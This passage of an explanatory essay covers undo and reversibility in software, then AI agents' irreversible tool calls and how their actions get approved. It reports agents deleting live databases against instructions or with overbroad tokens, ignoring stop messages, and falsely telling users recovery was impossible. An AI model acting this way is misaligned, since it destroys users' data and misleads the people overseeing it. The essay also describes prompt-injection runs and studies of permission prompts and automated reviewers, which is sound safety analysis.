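Each time the person presses Undo, the program takes the most recent command off the list, which programmers call a stack, and runs its inverse. Working backwards matters here because the training row's saved position is correct only after the program has reversed the sort.

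Etude and other early editors could undo only the last command. Editors that keep a longer list of commands can undo several, but in some of them, a user who undoes commands and then types something new can't return to the state before the first undo. The text editor Emacs avoids this by adding each undo to the end of the list as a new command. After commands A, B and C and one undo, the list is A, B, C, "reverse C". Because nothing leaves the list, the user can get back to any earlier state, and can also undo an accidental undo.

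### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment. Restoring it doesn't require an inverse for every command, which helps when the software is faulty. A faulty command may have changed things it wasn't supposed to, and its inverse would leave that damage in place.

But snapshots take up storage, and restoring one removes everything that has happened since, including the correct changes. Many systems therefore combine snapshots with a list of commands. A system might take a snapshot every night and, to return to its state at 2 p.m., restore last night's snapshot and rerun the day's commands up to that time. Martin Fowler (2005) points out in *Event Sourcing* that a system built this way never strictly needs inverses. Inverses can still save a lot of time, since reversing the last three commands is usually much quicker than rerunning a whole day's.

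### Removing one change and keeping the rest

People often want to remove one earlier change without losing the changes they made after it. Berlage notes in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that ordinary undo can't do this because it has to undo every later command first. Selective undo reverses a chosen command and leaves the later ones in place.

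This is especially useful in shared documents. Suppose Ann edits a paragraph and two colleagues then edit other paragraphs. When Ann presses Undo, she expects to reverse her own last change, although it is no longer the last change to the document. The program could undo all three edits and redo her colleagues' two, but Prakash and Knister warn that the colleagues might see their work briefly vanish for no apparent reason.

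Running the inverse of Ann's command by itself can also go wrong. In one of Prakash and Knister's examples, a document contains "abcd". One person inserts an "x" at position 4, which gives "abcxd", and another inserts a "y" at the start, which gives "yabcxd". If the first person presses Undo and the program deletes the character at position 4, it removes the "c" instead of the "x". Prakash and Knister's software accounts for the shift and deletes the character at position 5.

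Sometimes no adjustment can help, because the later change depends on the earlier one. Prakash and Knister describe a circle of radius 6. One command doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. If someone undoes the doubling by halving the current radius, the circle shrinks to 2, a size it has never been. If they then undo the second command, the radius goes back to 12 rather than the original 6. Prakash and Knister solve this by detecting such conflicts and refusing to undo a command until someone has undone the later ones that depend on it.

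This partly answers the Gobby user who didn't know who should be able to reverse his deletion in a shared text. Each person can reverse their own changes as long as nobody has built on them. When somebody has, the people involved still have to agree on what to do.

### A bank account as a list of events

Clerks used to keep bank ledgers in pen. They wrote each transaction on a new line and never altered the old ones, as LispCast's *But the World is Mutable* describes. A record that allows additions but not changes is called append-only. In event sourcing, software stores every change as an event in an append-only log and can work out the current state from the log.

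Ayende, in *Soft Deletes aren’t Append Only model*, gives the example of a bank clerk who mistypes a transfer and sends ten times the right amount. The bank doesn't delete the transaction. It adds another one that cancels it. With invented dates and amounts, the customer's account might look like this:

| Entry | Recorded | Takes effect | Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | 1 March | Deposit | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
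| 2 | 3 March | 3 March | Transfer to a plumber | −$500 | $500 |
| 3 | 5 March | 5 March | Wages | +$200 | $700 |
| 4 | 9 March | 3 March | Reversal of entry 2 | +$500 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 9 March | 3 March | Transfer to the plumber | −$50 | $1,150 |

To find the balance, the bank adds up the changes:

1,000 − 500 + 200 + 500 − 50 = 1,150.

The customer would have had the same amount if the clerk had typed $50 in the first place.

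The bank can also rebuild the balance for an earlier date, such as the end of 6 March, in two ways. The entries recorded by then add up to $700, the balance the customer would have seen that evening. The entries that took effect by then, including corrections recorded later, add up to $1,150. The bank needs the $700 figure to explain why a $900 payment failed on 6 March, and the $1,150 figure to calculate interest. Fowler's sample code stores the date each event took effect and the date it was recorded for this kind of reason.

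Whether a program can reverse an event also depends on how it describes the event. Fowler compares "add $10 to Martin's account" with "set Martin's account to $110". A program can reverse the first by subtracting $10, but it can reverse the second only if it also saved the old balance.

A reversing entry cancels one event but not its consequences. Suppose the bank automatically charges $10 whenever a balance falls below $600. The clerk's error would trigger this charge, and reversing the transfer wouldn't refund it. Fowler describes a more thorough correction, in which the system replaces the wrong event with the right one and recalculates everything after it. With the transfer at $50, the balance never falls below $600, so the recalculation leaves out the charge.

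Neither method gets the extra $450 back from the plumber. The bank can correct its customer's account by adding an entry to its own ledger, but someone still has to recover the money or bear the loss.

### When replay repeats a side effect

Rerunning old events can also cause problems outside the system. If the bank's software emails customers whenever it charges them, rebuilding a year of accounts could resend a year of emails. Fowler explains that outside systems can't distinguish a replay from the original processing. He recommends sending all outgoing messages through software called a gateway, which blocks them during a replay.

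Information from outside the system causes a different problem. Suppose the bank converted a payment from euros on 5 December and replays the event on 20 December. If the software looks up the exchange rate again, it may get a different rate and so a different balance. It has to use the rate from 5 December, which means either getting it from a service that keeps past rates or saving it at the time of the original conversion.

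Replay is also slow when the log is long. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing* notes that applications therefore usually keep precomputed results, such as a current list of orders, and update them as new events arrive. If one of these results is wrong, the system can discard it and rebuild it from the log.

Netflix and Walmart's Jet.com are among the companies that have used event sourcing, according to Overeem, Spoor and colleagues (2021). But Fowler says many programmers find it awkward to package every change as an event, and that features for changing a system's past are very hard to add if the system wasn't designed for them. A company that waits until after a bad error to add these features will probably be too late to use them on that error.

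### What Git keeps and what it loses

Programmers use Git, the program GitHub is built around, to save successive versions of their work as "commits". GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) stresses that each commit is a snapshot of the project, though people often think of it as a list of changes.

Git's *Undoing Things* says people can almost always recover anything they have committed, even from a deleted branch (a separate line of work). If they lose work they never committed, they will probably never see it again. A programmer who edits a file all afternoon without committing, and then tells Git to discard the changes, has no version from that afternoon to go back to. Git has the same weakness as a manual backup, because it keeps only the versions that someone tells it to save.

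Git doesn't keep abandoned commits forever. It keeps a log of where each branch has pointed, which helps people find commits that no longer belong to any branch. By default, log entries for such commits can expire after 30 days, and other entries after 90. Once nothing refers to a piece of data, Git's cleanup deletes it after a further grace period, which is two weeks by default.

Two Git commands with similar names undo commits in very different ways. Suppose a programmer commits a login page on Monday, a faulty price calculation on Tuesday and a help page on Wednesday.

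- If she reverts Tuesday's commit, Git adds a new commit that removes the price calculation. The help page stays, and all three original commits remain in the history.
- If she resets the branch to Monday's commit, Git moves the branch back to that point. Tuesday's and Wednesday's commits both drop out of it, so she loses the help page from the branch as well.

Reverting works like the bank's reversing entry. It is also a form of selective undo, so it has the same difficulty with dependent changes. If Wednesday's commit altered lines that Tuesday's had added, Git may be unable to revert Tuesday's commit automatically, and the programmer then has to resolve the conflict by hand.

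Git's manual tells programmers not to discard commits by resetting if they have already given them to somebody else. That person still has the old commits and may have built on them, so the two histories no longer match. A revert avoids this problem because it only adds to the history.

By default, Git's reset command leaves the programmer's files as they are. With the "hard" option, it overwrites them, including any uncommitted changes. With the "keep" option, it stops if the reset would affect a file that has uncommitted changes. A safety engineer would presumably prefer "keep", because it protects the work even if the programmer has forgotten about it, but the programmer has to choose that option.

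### A trip that fails at the third step

A database can usually treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something fails halfway, the database discards the unfinished changes before anyone else has used them. Transactions work badly for long tasks because other people have to wait for data they need. They may not work at all when the changes are in different companies' databases.

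In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones that each take effect immediately, which they called a saga. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* uses the example of someone booking a flight, a hotel and a rental car. If there are no cars left, the saga might proceed like this:

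1. The airline confirms the flight, and the system records how to cancel it.
2. The hotel confirms the room, and the system records how to cancel that too.
3. The car company turns down the booking.
4. The system cancels the room.
5. The system cancels the flight.

As with any compensation, the customer may not end up exactly where they started, because the airline might keep a $40 cancellation fee. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* points out that cancelling everything isn't always the best response. Someone who has a flight and a room may be happy to take a train from the airport.

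Other people can also act on a step before the system cancels it. If the saga briefly held the hotel's last room, another customer may have seen that the hotel was full and gone elsewhere. Cancelling the booking frees the room but doesn't bring that customer back.

Compensation can fail. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, recommends that the system retry a failed compensation and call a human operator if it keeps failing. Retrying is safe only if repeating the action has no further effect. A refund, for example, could carry a reference number so that the payment company ignores a second request with the same number. The guide also describes a race in which the system stops waiting for a slow payment and refunds it, and the original charge then goes through.

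The order of the steps matters a lot when one of them is irreversible. Suppose the flight costs $400 and the airline gives no refunds, while the hotel and the car company each turn down 2 per cent of bookings but allow free cancellation. If the system books the flight first, there is about a 4 per cent chance that a later step fails, so the expected loss is about $16 per flight. If it books the flight last, a failure at the hotel or the car company costs nothing. For the same reason, the system should send a confirmation email only after every step that might fail has succeeded.

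### Rewinding a mail server

Sagas deal with steps that fail visibly. An error that goes unnoticed for hours is harder to reverse, because people continue using the system and much of their work is worth keeping. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system built for this situation. It is intended for the people who run large computer systems, whose errors cause roughly 20 to 50 per cent of outages, according to studies cited in the paper.

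One of their examples is an administrator who sets up a spam filter wrongly on an email server, which then loses legitimate messages. She could restore a backup from before the change, but she would lose all the mail that had arrived since. Brown and Patterson's system instead has three stages:

- Rewind: the system restores the whole server to a snapshot from before the error.
- Repair: the administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else she needs to.
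- Replay: the system reruns everything that users and incoming mail have asked the server to do since then, this time with the correct filter.

For replay to work, the system has to record users' requests rather than the server's actions, since the server may have done the wrong thing. A separate program between the server and its users therefore logs each request before the server handles it. If the faulty filter deletes a message, the log still has a copy. The administrator can also replace the mail software during the repair, provided the new version accepts the same kinds of request.

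This protects against mistakes as well as slips. Even if the administrator believes her filter is correct until complaints start two days later, she can still deliver the missing mail.

### Messages that somebody has already read

Replay can change results that users have already seen. Suppose the corrected filter blocks a message that got through the first time and that the recipient has already read. The message would disappear from the mailbox without explanation.

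Brown and Patterson's system keeps a compact fingerprint of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message has disappeared or changed, the system puts a note in the mailbox with an explanation and an apology. If a message has newly appeared, it adds no note, because the purpose was to recover lost mail. It also ignores differences that nobody saw.

People may also have acted on what they read. If someone deleted a message because of its contents, and the replay changes those contents, they might no longer want to delete it. The system therefore cancels the deletion, because an unwanted message does less harm than a missing one. It then tells the user, who can delete the message again.

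The same problem affects people outside the system. When a badly configured server rejects a message, the sender normally gets a notice that delivery has failed, and may telephone instead or write to somebody else. After that notice goes out, Brown and Patterson's system won't deliver the message during a replay, because it cannot detect what the sender did next. To leave time for a repair, it delays the final notice, typically by four hours. Meanwhile, it notifies the sender that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying.

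Brown and Patterson's system repairs the mailboxes its administrator controls. It doesn't try to unsend email that has already left for other servers, and it can only delay what other people see or explain it to them.

### The costs of keeping everything

Brown and Patterson tested their system with a simulated load of 10,000 users. The system added about 0.06 to 0.5 seconds to typical sessions, a delay few people would notice. They estimated that the log would grow by 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, so even in 2003 a single 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of requests for all 10,000.

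Time was the bigger problem. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes because Brown and Patterson made the rewind itself reversible, which required copying many files. The storage device's own restore command took about 8 seconds but destroyed all later snapshots. Replay then ran only about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at the busiest times. At that speed, a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours to replay. Meanwhile, users could look at their mail but not change anything, and new messages would have to wait.

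Brown and Patterson thought they could make replay much faster, mainly by opening fewer connections to the mail server. Even so, their figures show why, when undo works by replay, it helps to notice errors early. Undoing an error takes longer with every hour that people keep using the system, which raises u in the earlier model.

The tests measured speed and storage, not whether administrators would recover from more of their errors. Brown and Patterson planned to study that separately with real people.

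### Having a record and being able to restore it

Companies often keep a log so that they can find out who did what. But an entry such as "Ann deleted customer 4172 at 14:05" can't be used to restore the customer's record, because it doesn't contain their address or orders. A snapshot can be used to restore the full record, but it doesn't show who deleted it or why.

A record can still help people work out a repair. Fowler describes a man who muddled his online accounts and phoned for help. The person who answered could see exactly what he had done and used that to work out a fix. Fowler adds that an ordinary log would have been enough, without event sourcing.

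Keeping enough data to reverse every change can conflict with a duty to erase some of it. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right in some circumstances to have a company delete their personal data. An append-only log is designed to prevent deletion, and a reversing entry leaves the original entry in place. Similarly, if a programmer accidentally commits a file of customers' addresses to Git and then reverts the commit, anyone with a copy of the repository can still find the addresses in its history.

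One solution is crypto-shredding, in which the system encrypts each person's data with a separate key and destroys that key when it has to erase the data. The log keeps all its entries, but nobody can read that person's encrypted data anymore. In its ledger, for example, the bank could encrypt the plumber's name and leave the amount readable, so that the balance would still add up.

This works only if no readable copy survives elsewhere. arc42's *Event Sourcing* includes a drill to check that people can't recover the data from the log, the snapshots or the precomputed results. Erasure is irreversible by design, so if someone destroys the wrong customer's key, no method that depends on the log can bring the data back. A company that erases data this way has good reason to add a grace period before destroying a key, as AWS does, though it can't wait longer than the law allows.

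## Which agent actions can be undone?

A company can make every change to its own database reversible, but its AI agent may use that database, a code repository, an email account and a payment service in a single task. Each service stores earlier states differently, if at all. Before letting an agent work without permission prompts, people need to know which of its tool calls can be reversed, and by whom.

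### Five levels

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five levels by what it would take to recover from them. The examples in the table are their draft labels for tools that work with Git and SQLite, a small database program.

| Level | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Show the changes waiting for a commit | Act |
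| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Make a commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost and an acceptable result | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes waiting for a commit | Ask every time |
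| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Run a command that writes to a database | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the actor has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The same deletion can therefore have different levels for actors with different authority. If someone empties the trash in an organization's Google Drive, only an administrator can restore the files, so the deletion is R3 for an agent with an ordinary user's account.

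Each tool's label reflects the worst thing it can do. A tool that writes to a database might correct one phone number or wipe a table with no backup, which is presumably why it gets R4. More specific rules can lower the label for a particular kind of call, but Waghmare and Sufi want positive evidence that the call is safe. For example, database commands that begin with "SELECT" normally only read data, but some can run functions that change it. Any tool the system doesn't recognise also gets R4.

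The scheme treats a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it later. But if a change triggers a notification, the label depends only on the change. An agent's moving a meeting would therefore count as restorable even if twelve people were emailed about it. That seems too lenient, since those people may have rearranged their day. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

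### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers (programs that each offer agents a group of related tools). They labelled 333 of the tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 per cent are irreversible (R4) by these labels and 15 per cent are restorable (R1).

These figures count each tool once, so a tool that closes an account counts as much as one that reads a file, although an agent may read hundreds of files for every account it closes. The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with the help of AI.

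Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and rated 148 tools. An AI had proposed 139 of these ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

The match rate of 51 per cent probably understates the agreement across all the tools, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool but only a sample of the others. Weighting each level by its number of tools gives about 74 per cent. However, the disagreement was greatest over the restorable tools, which an agent could use without asking. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, the review left one at R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4.

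Some of these differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The review also contained errors. For example, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file. Exact restoration by the agent itself is rare in both sets of labels, though neither set is a measurement.

Sorting tools this way may not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, most of them in customer service. Requiring confirmation for tools at R2 and above, and whenever data would leave the system, would have paused 1,904 of the 8,761 calls. The simpler rule of requiring confirmation before any change would have paused 1,895.

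The more elaborate rule did better against attacks. In 29 other runs, hidden instructions had led the agent to do what an attacker wanted, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call responsible. Their rule would have paused that call in all 29, compared with 18 for the crude rule. The 11 extra pauses all depended on their rule treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

### Undoing the agent's work and losing a colleague's

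Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo works when somebody else has used the file or database since the agent's action. In the file test, an agent edited a document, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the software then tried to remove the agent's edit using one of three methods. One method, a three-way merge, compares the copy saved before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed.

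| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Put it back only if nobody has edited the file since | Restores the file | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |
| Three-way merge | Restores the file | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops and changes nothing |

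The results were the same in all four versions of the document. The first method always restored the original file, which is what people usually mean by a successful undo, but it also destroyed any work the colleague had done.

In the Git test, an agent made a commit and a contributor then added another. The undo command moved the branch back by one commit, which removed the contributor's commit instead of the agent's. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the loss was small. Another version of the command first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest and, because it wasn't, left the branch unchanged.

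Undoing an ordinary commit with nothing after it fully restored the previous state. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the undo restored the files but lost the markers that Git keeps while a merge is in progress. The R1 label for commits therefore needs an exception for merge commits.

A check on undo can miss lost data if it compares only the first and last states. In the database test, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so the undo would have passed such a check.

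Changes to existing rows were easier to handle. SQLite's rollback command cancels only uncommitted changes, and the agent's tool had already committed each one. But software that had saved the old value could restore it unless someone had changed the row since, in which case it left the newer value in place.

Even for closing a browser tab, how much can be undone depends on the browser and what the tab held. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox that Waghmare and Sufi tested, reopening a tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

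These were all small tests on invented data. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases where recovery might fail, and the agent and the colleague always took turns instead of writing at the same time. The tests show some ways undo can fail, but not how often it does.

### Is a sent email compensable?

*Revisable by Design* divides an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. It has no separate class for recovery that needs another person. It classifies a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi classify a message to outsiders as irreversible.

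A correction is enough to fix some mistaken emails but not others, so the stricter label is the safer default for an email tool as a whole. A system that checks each message could give some of them the more lenient label.

The paper is about people who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent has researched venues, drafted a guest list and booked a restaurant, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The user can freely keep or discard the research and the draft. The booking may carry a cancellation fee, which better planning by the agent can't avoid once the booking exists. If the agent has made a nonrefundable payment, it can't fully meet the new request.

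This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, but it suggests two ways designers can help. They can give tools a cancel option, or have the agent leave irreversible steps until last, as in the earlier example of the nonrefundable flight.

Under the paper's recovery rule, an agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request and reverses the work from that step onward. In a test with simulated tools, an agent that followed this rule threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for one that reversed everything and started again. Another language model scored their results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that knew about the new request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither recovery method made up for learning of it late.

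*Revisable by Design* also defines a "reversibility ratio", the share of the available tools that either change nothing or are exactly reversible:

ρ = (tools with no effect + reversible tools) / all tools.

For Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, ρ is (333 + 31) / 536, or about 0.68. The paper infers that, on average, at least 1 − ρ of an agent's steps will cause unavoidable loss if the user changes the request. Here that would be at least 32 steps in every 100. This holds if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent that mostly reads files could take far fewer such steps with the same tools.

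### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best figure for actual use is much lower than the 21 per cent of tools in the registry that have an R4 label. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made with the company's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures can be right because agents can have many dangerous tools and seldom use them.

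Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, so it often couldn't have determined whether a deleted file had a backup, or whether a payment was real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually reverse changes to files. Tasks with long runs of file edits also contributed more calls to the sample than tasks that needed only a few calls.

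A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Real calls aren't independent. One agent may edit code all day without doing anything irreversible, while another spends the day sending customers emails that can't be taken back, so the average rate of irreversible actions is a poor guide to any particular agent. Most irreversible actions are presumably correct, such as emailing an answer to a customer who asked a question.

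### What people report when files go missing

The largest collection of error reports is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm.

Among reports in the first two groups that gave enough information to assess recovery, 40 per cent described losses that nobody could recover. Another 29 per cent described losses that took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from backups, and 31 per cent described losses that were easy to reverse, for example with a Git command. The unrecoverable cases included total losses, such as personal files with no backup, and partial ones, such as a programmer's uncommitted work. Some involved leaked passwords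 or keys, which can't be made secret again by recovering files.

Several errors look much like human slips. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is shorthand for the user's home folder on many systems, and deleted the home folder instead. Other errors resemble mistakes, as when an agent that was supposed to archive some files deleted them.

The 40 per cent is a share of reported errors, not of all the errors agents make. Someone who loses a file and gets it back ten seconds later has little reason to write about it, while someone who loses a year of photographs may tell everyone. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 900 are easy to reverse and 100 are permanent. If people report 1 per cent of the reversible errors and 20 per cent of the permanent ones, 20 of the 29 reports will be about permanent errors. That is 69 per cent of the reports, although only 10 per cent of the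 errors were permanent.

Public reports also exaggerate how quickly people notice harm, because people can't report a loss they never discovered. Where this was clear from the reports, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm immediately, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent stayed unaware. The unaware users are included only because security researchers reported those cases.

Agents often failed to tell users about their mistakes. In 68 per cent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 per cent it gave a false account, and in one of these reports it invented recovery steps. This makes users less likely to notice an error while they can still reverse it.

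Users' approvals played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside that file to run. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many prompts with too little information lead people to allow everything.

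That is plausible, but 80 reports out of 290 (28 per cent) don't establish that automatic approval is more dangerous. The share may only reflect how common automatic approval is, since Anthropic found that users of its programming agent approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions when they were new and over 40 per cent when they were experienced. The two samples cover different products, so the comparison is loose. The 31 uninformative prompts are better evidence for the complaint, because more careful reading wouldn't have told those users what they needed to know.

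### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent not to make any changes, but it still had the access it needed to delete the data.

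Replit's rollback feature returned a project to an earlier checkpoint. According to The Stack, the company's documentation stated that this covered changes to the database. The agent told Lemkin that rollback couldn't work in this case and that every version of the database was gone. He tried it anyway, and in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work".

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore. People who need to undo an agent's action should look for the recovery route in the service, or ask its staff, rather than rely on the agent's description. Replit later began separating development databases from live ones, which is closer to the safety engineers' preference for removing the hazard. It also worked on its rollback feature and on a planning-only mode for the agent.

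The second case offered more ways to recover the data, but most of them failed. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on a test version of the company's system when its login details didn't match. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

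The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the company hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to choose.

There were three ways the data might have come back:

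- Railway held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but only when someone deleted them through its website. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once.
- PocketOS had backups of the volume, but the same command made them appear to be gone as well.
- Railway kept separate backups at another site in case of fires or hardware failures. These worked.

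Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the PocketOS data an AI agent had deleted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Once Railway's chief executive was in touch with PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, staff restored the data within 30 minutes.

Another Railway customer reported on 13 April that they had used the same command to delete one of two volumes and had chosen the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't say whether an agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

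Railway says it keeps offsite backups whether or not customers set up their own, so it may have had a copy of this volume too. If it did, the difference between R3 and R4 was whether anyone at the company looked for it. Crane's post about his loss had millions of views, and his case reached the chief executive.

Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person by text message. Typing the volume's name wouldn't be enough, because an agent can include the name in its command, much as Heroku's "confirm" setting allows. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Customers themselves can now reverse the command that destroyed PocketOS's database.

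The 48-hour delay suits a live database, because customers complain within minutes when the database disappears. But if an agent deletes a volume of old invoices at six on a Friday evening, the delay will end before anyone is back at work on Monday.

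## Who should approve an agent's actions

Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to reverse a deletion. It can't help when an agent emails the wrong person or pays the wrong bill, so actions like these need approval beforehand. The user could approve every action, or set rules in advance about which actions may go ahead. Or a second AI model could review each action and stop the dangerous ones.

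### The best case for each answer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes the best case for keeping people involved. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what makes an action acceptable, including which files the user cares about and how much risk they will take. The user already knows these facts, but even a very capable model can't supply them if nobody has told it. The paper adds that an attack that misleads the agent may also mislead a second model checking it.

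They also point to existing agent products. By their count in April 2026, 15 of 21 asked for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This argument weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default in its programming agent, with manual prompts as a fallback.

Rules set in advance are exact. If a user allows an agent to read files only in one project folder, ordinary software can immediately check every request against that rule, and the checks don't become less reliable with repetition. The user decides once, with time to think. Of the three answers, this is the closest to what safety engineers call an engineering control, because the limit holds whatever the user or the agent is doing.

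But a fixed rule can't determine whether deleting all the temporary files in a folder is harmless in a particular project. A model can compare the command with what the user asked for, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Wang and colleagues concede that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

### An instruction the agent lost

Whoever approves an action, software has to hold it back until they decide. Summer Yue, who directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta according to Fortune (2026), learned this in February 2026 from an agent called OpenClaw. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation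 to make room, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

The agent began deleting email in bulk. Yue sent it three messages from her phone telling it to stop, the last in capitals, but it carried on. To stop it, she had to run to the computer it was working on.

Her instruction was only part of the model's input, so it had no effect once that text was gone. The software that runs the tool calls controls permission prompts, so a prompt would have held back each deletion until she approved it, even after the model lost her instruction. Jason Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent was not binding either.

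An enforced prompt would have protected Yue's inbox only if she had read it. With thousands of messages to sort, she might have faced a very long run of similar requests. (The commands in her screenshot put messages in the trash, so she could probably have recovered many of them anyway.)

### One dangerous command among many

When Anthropic announced the change of default, it published the largest test of how well people answer such prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

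Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. If each command had needed approval from both, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6 per cent, which is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer blocked alone.

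Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier model, the break-even point for an irreversible action with an hour at stake was about 8 per cent. By that measure, the testers' answers were useful early in a session but not after 50 or more prompts.

People probably do better on their own projects than the testers did in the experiment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no files of their own to lose. They knew somebody was evaluating them and may have assumed nothing in a test could do real damage. But the command was plainly dangerous, and many real errors are harder to spot.

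Planting one command per person also means that the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, not the same people as they tired. People who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Even so, the fall fits the laboratory findings on repeated warnings, and the reviewer's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Figures from ordinary use are less clear. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts. At that rate, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day rejects six, so people don't press yes every time. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer.

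That comparison favours the reviewer, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the system flags harmless sessions more readily in one mode, that mode will look safer than it is. And the company was arguing for its own product, although it published the study's design with the result.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

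Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the reviewer works and reports its errors. The software sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

- Reading and searching files goes ahead without review, because it changes nothing.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them with a tool such as Git.
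- Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the reviewer.

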